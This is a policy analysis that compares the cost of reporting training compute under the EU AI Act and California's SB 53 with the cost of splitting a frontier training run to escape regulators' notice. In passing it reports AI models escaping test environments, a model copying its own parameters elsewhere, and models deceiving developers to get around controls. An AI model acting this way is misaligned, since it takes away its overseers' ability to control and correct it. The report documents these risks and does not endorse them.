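# The cost of reporting training compute compared with the cost of splitting a frontier training run

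## The two costs and the training run used to compare them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the largest models take more than 10^26. The European Union and California place extra duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute, and the US federal government did so for a time. A developer might be tempted to avoid these duties by splitting a training run across distant sites, where an authority would be less likely to notice it. But splitting a run wastes chip time, requires extra engineering and causes delay. The incentive to split therefore depends on how the cost of complying compares with the cost of splitting.

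### Why laws count operations

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's performance, in operations per second, to the car's speed. Training compute is a total, so it does not depend on how many chips were used, how fast they ran or where they were located.

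Lawmakers who want to single out the most capable models can't know what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it, but compute offers a rough forecast. As developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities improve less evenly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance rose well above chance at about 2×10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for a nearly right answer. The article responds that people often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether a sum is correct or whether a car crashed.

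A developer can also estimate training compute before training starts, and an authority can verify it afterwards. Because training near the frontier costs millions of dollars, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. The weakness of the measure is that a model's ability also depends on method. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms contribute as much as doubling the compute budget every nine months, so increasingly capable models can stay below a fixed threshold. The article therefore treats the threshold as an initial filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny.

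| Rule | Compute threshold (operations) | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Adopted 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Signed 2025 |
| Former US federal rules (Executive Order 14110) | 10^26 | Issued 2023, revoked 2025 |

Between 2010 and May 2024, the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds equals about a year and a half of growth. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long phase in which a model learns from a large general dataset, whereas the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation. A model can therefore be closer to the European threshold than its published estimate would indicate.

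### The compute report and the triggered duties

Crossing a threshold can lead to two kinds of obligation, a compute report and triggered duties, and the duties cost far more. A compute report notifies an authority that a model or computing cluster has passed, or will pass, the threshold. The developer already needed most of that information to plan and pay for the run. Triggered duties are everything else the developer must then do, such as assessing risks, publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. This work takes more people, and much of it recurs for as long as the developer keeps training and releasing models.

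A developer that objects only to the notice would be weighing the full cost of a split run against the cost of some paperwork. A developer that wants to escape the triggered duties would avoid a larger cost, and perhaps also burdens such as a later release date or the publication of facts it would rather keep private. Even then, the relevant figure is the incremental compliance cost, meaning the cost of work the developer does only because the law requires it. A company that already tests its models for dangerous abilities, for example, saves nothing on those tests by hiding a run.

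Splitting a run also doesn't change the developer's duties. The thresholds apply to the total for the model, so four sites that each perform 2.5×10^25 operations have together trained a model with 10^26. A developer that kept such a run secret would be in breach of those duties. Splitting the run would make training less efficient in return for a lower chance that anyone finds out.

### One site or several

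Chips in a large training run have to communicate constantly. In data parallelism, several copies of the model train at once, each on its own share of the data, and they combine their parameter adjustments before continuing. In conventional training this exchange happens at every step, and any chips that have to wait for it sit idle. Developers have therefore put their chips in a single data centre and connected them with specialised equipment.

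Electricity demand is now a reason to split training runs across sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, the amount used by around 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few places can deliver that much to one customer. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, although neither company has published how far apart the sites were. Unused fibre-optic cable across the United States could carry the traffic between such sites. Low-communication training, in which sites exchange results only after many steps of working alone, can reduce the need for synchronisation by a factor of up to 500.

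A split run trains one model on chips at separate sites, joined by links much slower than those inside a data centre. The reason for splitting affects the economics, even when the engineering is identical. A company that splits a run because no single site has enough power is choosing between a somewhat wasteful run and a smaller or later one. It can still file its compute report. Its willingness to bear the cost shows that splitting can make commercial sense during a power shortage, but this is weak evidence of what a company would give up to avoid regulation.

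Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run to escape government oversight. They consider it more feasible than it used to be and are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it. If a developer could have trained at one site, the entire loss of efficiency is a cost of evasion. If it would have split the run anyway, it has already budgeted for most of that loss, and evasion adds less to its costs. The comparison that follows mainly concerns developers with a free choice, since only they would split a run because of the law.

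In volunteer projects, startups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained models with around 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, using chips on different continents. Those models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. Kryś and colleagues caution that the projects aimed to prove the idea feasible and had not yet tried for the best performance, so the gap may narrow.

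### A run of 10^26 operations

To compare the two costs one needs a training run with a price. Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each of which performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with a formula that, in slightly simplified form, reads:

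cost = operations ÷ (useful operations per chip per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The whole cluster performs 4×10^19 operations a second. It reaches 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, using 69.4 million chip-hours at a cost of about $139 million. It passes the European threshold of 10^25 within the first three days, at a cost of about $14 million. A developer that wanted to stop there could use 10,000 chips for 29 days at the same cost.

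In the same example, if a split run gets 99% of the useful training that the same chips would deliver at one site, the lost 1% costs about $1.4 million.

The assumed speed is somewhat generous. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, has a peak of 9.89×10^14 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the example assumes that the chips run at about 40% of their peak. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training. They lower their estimate because their figures are for the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. The example run would cost about $160 million at 35% and about $375 million at 15%. Reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model attempts tasks and its attempts are scored, uses the chips less efficiently, so a run with a great deal of it would cost more per operation. Training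 at lower numerical precision reduces the cost per operation because the same chip then has a higher peak.

H100 rents have changed considerably. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows contract rents of $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026, still below the $2.70 to $3.40 of early 2023. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an index of completed rentals at $2.74 and, from a different dataset, a median advertised rate of $3.53.

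| Basis for the price | Dollars per chip-hour | Cost of the 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | 1.70 | $118 million |
| The example | 2.00 | $139 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | $163 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | 2.74 | $190 million |
| Advertised rate, October 2026 | 3.53 | $245 million |

Two dollars was therefore a low price for an H100 by the autumn of 2026. Prices may have fallen since then. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays a report by the news outlet The Information that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within a few weeks in November. Those chips are newer than the H100, and short-term prices rarely affect long contracts already signed. Rent is also not a simple measure of demand for AI. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents and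 the price of tokens, the units in which AI companies bill for use of their models, moved in opposite directions during the year.

Pricing a chip-hour at $2 makes splitting look somewhat cheaper, relative to compliance, than it would have been at October's prices, because the cost of wasted chip time depends on the rental price and the cost of writing a risk assessment does not. The generous assumption about chip speed has the same effect.

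The hourly rent is best understood as the value of chip time that a developer already controls and could use for something else. A developer would not normally hire 100,000 chips for a month at any of these rates. AI laboratories mostly secure large clusters on contracts of four or five years, and when SemiAnalysis tried to rent 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out.

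### What the $139 million leaves out

The figure covers one successful final run. It excludes earlier experiments, failed runs and the salaries of the people who designed the model. It also includes no wasted cluster time. Goodput is the share of a cluster's time that produces training progress the developer keeps. At 90% goodput, the run would take 32 days and cost about $154 million.

The experiments are by far the larger expense. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. They found a similar pattern in the stock-market filings of two much smaller Chinese developers, where final runs made up 12.3% of compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. At OpenAI's ratio, a developer that spent $139 million on final training would spend well over $1 billion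 on other research compute. Research staff are also a large expense. A 2024 study by the research institute Epoch AI attributed 29% to 49% of the development cost of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to them.

The comparison can leave out most of this spending, because a developer pays its researchers and runs its experiments whether the final run takes place at one site or at five. It should include only the extra spending on engineers who make the sites work together and on the trials needed to show that a split run will train properly.

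Current frontier runs cost more than the example. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That implies that the cost has roughly doubled each year, which is slower than the 2.4-fold annual growth Epoch AI had measured from 2016 onwards. Epoch AI had projected from that earlier rate that runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. These estimates spread the purchase price of the hardware over its working life and add electricity, so they are not directly comparable with a rental bill. As a rough guide, $300 million at the example's prices would buy a little over 2×10^26 operations. The example run has therefore only just reached the Californian threshold. For a run three times its size, each percent of lost efficiency would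 cost three times as much, about $4.2 million, but there is no obvious reason why the compute report should cost more.

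## What the EU AI Act asks of a developer above the threshold

The example run would pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations on its third day. Under the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), a model above that threshold is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform many different tasks. A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market, for example by harming public health, safety or fundamental rights.

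Developers read the Act alongside two other documents. The *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets the Act. They don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is a set of voluntary measures with three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Following the Code is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises developers whether or not they have signed the Code.

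### Which models the threshold covers

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as amended up to 27 July 2026, still gives the original threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the law presumes "high impact capabilities". The Commission must adjust the figure when technical progress makes that necessary. It can do so by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that needs no new law, but does not appear to have done so by December 2026. The Omnibus, a package of amendments from the summer of 2026, changed other parts of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists delays to the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

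The European Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission notes in its FAQ that a model's autonomy and ability to use tools can be decisive.

The duties apply to whoever places the model on the EU market, including through a chatbot, a download or a programming interface. They apply regardless of where the developer is based or the model was trained, so a model trained in the United States and sold in Europe is covered. Internal use can also count, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the example of a model used for internal processes that are essential to a service for third parties.

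A developer that keeps its model off the EU market is outside these rules. It can still supply the model to customers elsewhere who build products with it, provided it clearly rules out distribution and use in the Union. A company could therefore lawfully avoid the European duties without splitting a training run, though it would give up its European revenue.

Basic documentation duties begin well below 10^25 operations. They apply to general-purpose models, and the European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations (about $139,000 at the example's prices) and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A developer that passed off its 10^26 run as one of 9×10^24 would still have to provide this documentation.

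### Estimating the compute

A developer has to estimate its training compute before the large pre-training run starts. The European Commission accepts any method, as long as the developer's best judgement is that the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer should record its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission's guidelines describe two common methods, one based on hardware use and the other on the model's design.

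The hardware-based formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve. The example run uses 100,000 chips for 2.5 million seconds. Each chip has a peak of 9.89×10^14 operations a second and utilisation is about 40%, so C is about 10^26 operations.

The architecture-based approach counts the operations that the model's design requires. For some large language models of the dense type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the guidelines offer an approximation:

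C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations.

The hardware formula works equally well for a split run. N includes the chips at every site. If the sites have different chips, the developer uses a weighted average of their peak speeds. If the number of chips changes during training, it calculates each period separately and adds the results. Time spent waiting for a slow link lowers U and lengthens L, which leaves C unchanged. If the split run needs extra operations to reach the same quality, those also count, so the developer reports a larger total than if it had trained at one site.

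An operation counts the same at any numerical precision. A developer that saves money by training at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision therefore gets no closer to an exemption.

The total covers more than pre-training. As a general rule, the Commission wants developers to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Included in the total | Left out of the total |
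|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any earlier models whose weights the developer merges or builds on | Training a "parent" model from which the new model learns by distillation |
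| Any other compute that directly updates the model's parameters | Exploratory research, failed data experiments and auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward the total. Based on Denain and Wu's figures, the exception for research would probably exclude much of a developer's research and development compute.

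The 30% margin matters only near the threshold. A developer that reports 10^26 could be wrong by 3×10^25 in either direction and still be far above 10^25. A developer that expects to use 9×10^24 could cross the threshold within the same margin, ending up at 1.17×10^25. The Commission therefore tells developers with estimates below the threshold to monitor their compute closely during training and afterwards. Later fine-tuning by the same developer adds to the total, because the guidelines treat everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as a single model.

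### Notifying the Commission

The compute report itself is short. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* page shows no change to this deadline after the Omnibus. For a planned run, the two weeks begin when the developer's estimate exceeds 10^25, usually before training starts. A developer that finished its estimate four weeks before the example run would have to notify the Commission at least two weeks before the run began.

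The European Commission expects the notice to contain two things in particular:

- the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3×10^25;
- a description of how the developer arrived at it, including any approximations.

Neither concerns the location of the chips, so a developer that openly split its run would give the same information as one that trained in a single data centre.

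Sending the notice has a public consequence, because the Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A developer that wants to keep the scale of its training private may dislike the public list more than the paperwork.

Developers can contest the classification when they notify the Commission. They bear the burden of proving that their model, despite its compute, falls short of the most advanced models. The Commission expects them to provide actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises them to add details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. Developers can also argue that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk, but they can't rely on safeguards they have added or plan to add, because the Commission regards those as part of managing the risk.

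The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day the developer learns of the decision, but the developer has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission rejects them, the model keeps its classification. If the Commission designates a smaller model on its own initiative, the developer has a separate appeal route, which opens only after six months and requires new evidence.

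The developer of the example run is unlikely to succeed in contesting the model's systemic-risk classification, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and 10^26 exceeds it tenfold. The developer of a model at 1.2×10^25 has a better case, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones of the day, which now use far more compute than when lawmakers set the threshold. A written submission with benchmark results would probably cost that developer much less than splitting a run.

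A company that modifies somebody else's model may also have to notify the Commission. Under the guidelines, it counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too. For a model from the example run, a third of the compute would be about 3.3×10^25 operations, or $46 million of chip time. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently this large.

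### Documentation at release

The remaining obligations are triggered duties, although many developers would owe some of them anyway. Article 53, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces in its amended form, applies to general-purpose models in general. It requires four items:

- technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request;
- information for companies that build products on the model;
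- a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- a public summary of the content used for training.

All four must be ready when the model goes on the market. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the Union before then.

Under Annex XI of the Act, the technical documentation must cover the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, release date and licence, as well as the training method, the main design choices and the origin of the data. The developer must also give the compute used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The compute figure therefore appears in both the notice to the Commission and the technical documentation. The Commission can prescribe how developers measure compute and energy for this documentation.

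Above 10^25 FLOP, Annex XI also requires the developer to describe in detail how it evaluated the model and what the results were. The developer must also describe any adversarial testing, changes such as fine-tuning, and, where relevant, how the software components fit together. These additions are part of the cost of crossing the threshold, but most of the documentation would exist even if the model stayed below it.

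Crossing the threshold is a bigger change for developers that release their models under free and open-source licences. They lose their exemptions from preparing technical documentation, giving information to other companies and appointing a representative.

### Evaluation, mitigation, incidents and security

Article 55 contains the most demanding duties, and they apply only to models with systemic risk. The developer must:

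- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the Union;
- record serious incidents and report them, together with possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Much of this work begins before release, because the European Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run and expects the developer to assess and reduce risks throughout. A developer can use some measures, such as a security programme or a risk procedure, for several models, but evaluations must be specific to each model.

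The security duty covers physical infrastructure, so its cost could rise with the number of sites. A developer that openly trains at five sites has to pay to protect five buildings and the links between them, even if it complies with the rest of the law.

The Commission reads "serious incident" broadly, to include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. The term also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying its own parameters to another location.

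### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 sets few dates and doesn't specify what form the risk assessment should take. The Code's safety and security chapter supplies the dates and the form, mainly through two documents.

The Safety and Security Framework describes how the developer assesses and manages systemic risks across its models. It defines risk levels, explains when a risk is acceptable and assigns responsibility within the company. It also sets points during development, such as after a certain amount of training compute, when the developer runs lighter evaluations. The developer must give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of confirming it.

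The Safety and Security Model Report describes a single model, the risks the developer identified, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers release acceptable. The Code requires developers to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers generally also need independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The Commission has said it will take into account how new the market for such evaluators is.

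A signatory meets the obligations in roughly this order:

| Item | When it is due | Needed before release? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate | Before the large pre-training run | Yes | Compute report |
| Notice to the Commission | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | Yes, for a planned crossing | Compute report |
| Arguments against classification | With the notice | Optional | Compute report |
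| Safety and Security Framework | Within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release | Yes | Triggered duty |
| Technical file, information for other companies, copyright policy, training summary | By release | Yes | Triggered duty, mostly from 10^23 |
| Evaluations and safeguards | During development, with a full assessment before release | Yes | Triggered duty |
| Safety and Security Model Report | By release | Yes | Triggered duty |
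| Serious incident reports | Two to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | No | Triggered duty |
| Update of the Model Report | At least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with exceptions | No | Triggered duty |
| Review of the Framework | At least every 12 months | No | Triggered duty |

The Code lets a developer acting in good faith deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. This makes paperwork alone less likely to delay a launch, but the developer must still complete the risk assessment before releasing the model.

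A developer has two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The cost of this reporting depends on which incidents occur, so nobody can price it fully in advance.

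### Developers that have not signed

Developers must meet the duties covered by the Code whether or not they sign it. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission says that a developer that opts out of a chapter cannot rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the duties that chapter covers.

A company that has not signed the Code must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares these measures with those in the Code. The company would therefore have to study the Code closely despite not signing it. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works.

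A developer that refuses to sign the Code has more freedom over its methods but may have to handle more correspondence. The Code's deadlines don't bind it directly, but it must still meet the Act's, including the two weeks for the notice. Signing also helps if the Commission fines the developer, since the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

### Enforcement since August 2026

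The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them during the first year. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but this grace period does not cover new training runs.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can also demand documents, order a developer to reduce a risk and have a model recalled from the market.

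The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for a deliberate or negligent breach, misleading answers, ignoring an order or refusing access to a model. It must first give the developer a hearing, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

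The Commission can fine a developer just for failing to notify it. The duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even if the Commission discovers the model much later. A developer that concealed a run would therefore also accumulate breaches of Article 55, and the length of an infringement affects the size of the fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely to be right, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers.

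Some requests dealt with safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. These accounts describe questions about the duties that apply above the threshold and the documentation under Article 53, so they offer little evidence of how actively the AI Office looks for unreported training runs.

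In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) relayed a report by the German technology site Heise that connected formal requests sent to several companies with incidents in which AI models had escaped their test environments. These may be the safety requests sent in August. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine advanced models without depending on what developers told it.

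The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a complaint tool and a confidential whistleblower channel, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The whistleblower channel matters most for a secret split run, because the engineers who connect the sites would know about the run. Public reports up to early December 2026 describe information requests but no fine against a provider of a general-purpose model.

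## What California's SB 53 and similar state laws ask

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and a developer that crosses it has less to do than under EU law. The act requires no notice like the one developers send to the European Commission, so its entire cost comes from the duties that crossing the threshold triggers.

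SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have created a state board to oversee frontier developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Before passing SB 53, legislators dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million.

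### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has started training one and intends to pass the threshold, so a company acquires the status at the start of a planned run.

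A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small AI laboratory inside a large group counts as large. A startup could still fall below the threshold, because it could pay for the example run, which costs about $139 million, with investors' money while earning very little.

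The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer might use 9×10^25 operations for pre-training, costing about $125 million at the example's prices, and another 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1×10^26 would make the model a frontier model. The example run uses exactly 10^26 operations, and the legal definition requires more than that, so any fine-tuning would bring the model within the definition.

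The statute is much briefer on measurement than the European guidelines. It has no formula, no margin of error and no rule on synthetic data. It also doesn't spell out whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model must add that developer's compute to its own. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists several choices that California makes in implementing the law, including which companies should be subject to it and how detailed their safety documents should be.

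### The duties

Some duties apply to every frontier developer and others only to large ones:

| Duty | Who | When | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report with basic facts about the model | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments, added to that report | Large only | By the same date | The public |
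| Frontier AI framework | Large only | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large only | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Disclosure of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours of that discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
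| Notice of whistleblower rights | All frontier developers | On permanent display, or in writing every year | Employees who handle safety risks |
| Anonymous internal reporting channel | Large only | Monthly updates to the person who reported | Employees who handle safety risks |

A large developer that released three new frontier models in a year and followed the default schedule would produce three transparency reports, four summaries of internal risk and one framework review.

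A smaller frontier developer's transparency report is very short, covering only the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer adds summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework.

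"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in the law. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
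- escape from the control of the developer or user.

Harmful manipulation, which signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must assess for every model, is not on the list.

The framework is the largest document. In it, a large developer explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them, reduces the risks, and reviews that work before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover outside assessment, industry standards, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, and updates to the framework itself. It must also address the risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the possibility that a model gets around oversight.

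SB 53 sets no minimum standard for managing catastrophic risks. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, developers only have to describe whether and how they manage them. A developer can therefore decide how much work its framework involves, but it must follow the framework it publishes. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, as long as it explains the redactions where possible and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

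Incident reporting is also lighter than in Europe. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. In California, the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, whereas the European definition includes theft alone. A model that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone would qualify only if it caused harm on a catastrophic scale, or if it deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

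SB 53's whistleblower rules forbid developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. These protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably leave out most of the engineers who connect the sites of a split run. Legislators removed contractors from these protections. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 preserves.

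### Whether the law asks for a compute figure

SB 53 does not require developers to disclose how much compute they used to train a model, that a training run has passed 10^26 operations, or where they trained the model. Training compute is not among the required contents of the transparency report, the framework or the incident report, and the summaries of risk from internal use cover what a model might do.

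The developer still has to know whether the law applies, but it will already have an estimate of the run's compute from planning it. A published transparency report is at most weak evidence that a model exceeded the threshold, since developers also publish them voluntarily.

A company that only wanted to keep its training compute private would therefore gain nothing in California by splitting a run. The law also protects much of what large developers must submit. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, the Office of Emergency Services accepts incident reports and summaries of internal risk confidentially. Both are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish information about incidents, but only in anonymous, combined form.

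But an official who sees no transparency report can't tell whether the developer stayed below the threshold or ignored the law. With this problem in mind, legislators instructed the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to favour ones that outsiders can verify. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the deadline for the first recommendations, and the department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. The department can only advise, so the threshold stays at 10^26 unless the Legislature changes it.

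### Overlap with documents developers already published

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and it describes how the company tests models, protects their weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic says much of the framework grew out of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy from 2023. The company has kept both documents, using the framework for legal compliance and the policy for what it considers best practice.

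The yearly review is unlikely to add much to Anthropic's schedule. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Other developers also have frameworks to draw on, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that adopted comparable ones after Anthropic's first version.

The transparency report overlaps even more with existing practice. Developers commonly release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, safety tests and risks. Under SB 53, a system card that contains the required information counts as the transparency report. Anthropic already issued system cards with its new models, so it only has to check that each card includes every item on the state's list.

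Anthropic supported the bill and had some reason to present it as easy to follow. Its account also describes how the law's requirements overlap with existing voluntary policies better than it describes the extra work involved. A company can revise a voluntary policy at any time, but once it publishes a framework under SB 53, breaching that framework breaks the law. Lawyers therefore have to examine wording that previously had no legal force. The quarterly summaries, the incident procedure and the internal reporting channel may also be new work, depending on what a company already had.

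### Penalties and enforcement in 2026

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The violations are failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false statement about risk or its own compliance, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. It does not apply to frontier developers below the revenue threshold, but employees of any frontier developer can sue over retaliation.

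In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework called for protection against deception and sabotage by models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It pointed to the safety report published with the model, where it had limited the requirement to models that also had long-range autonomy.

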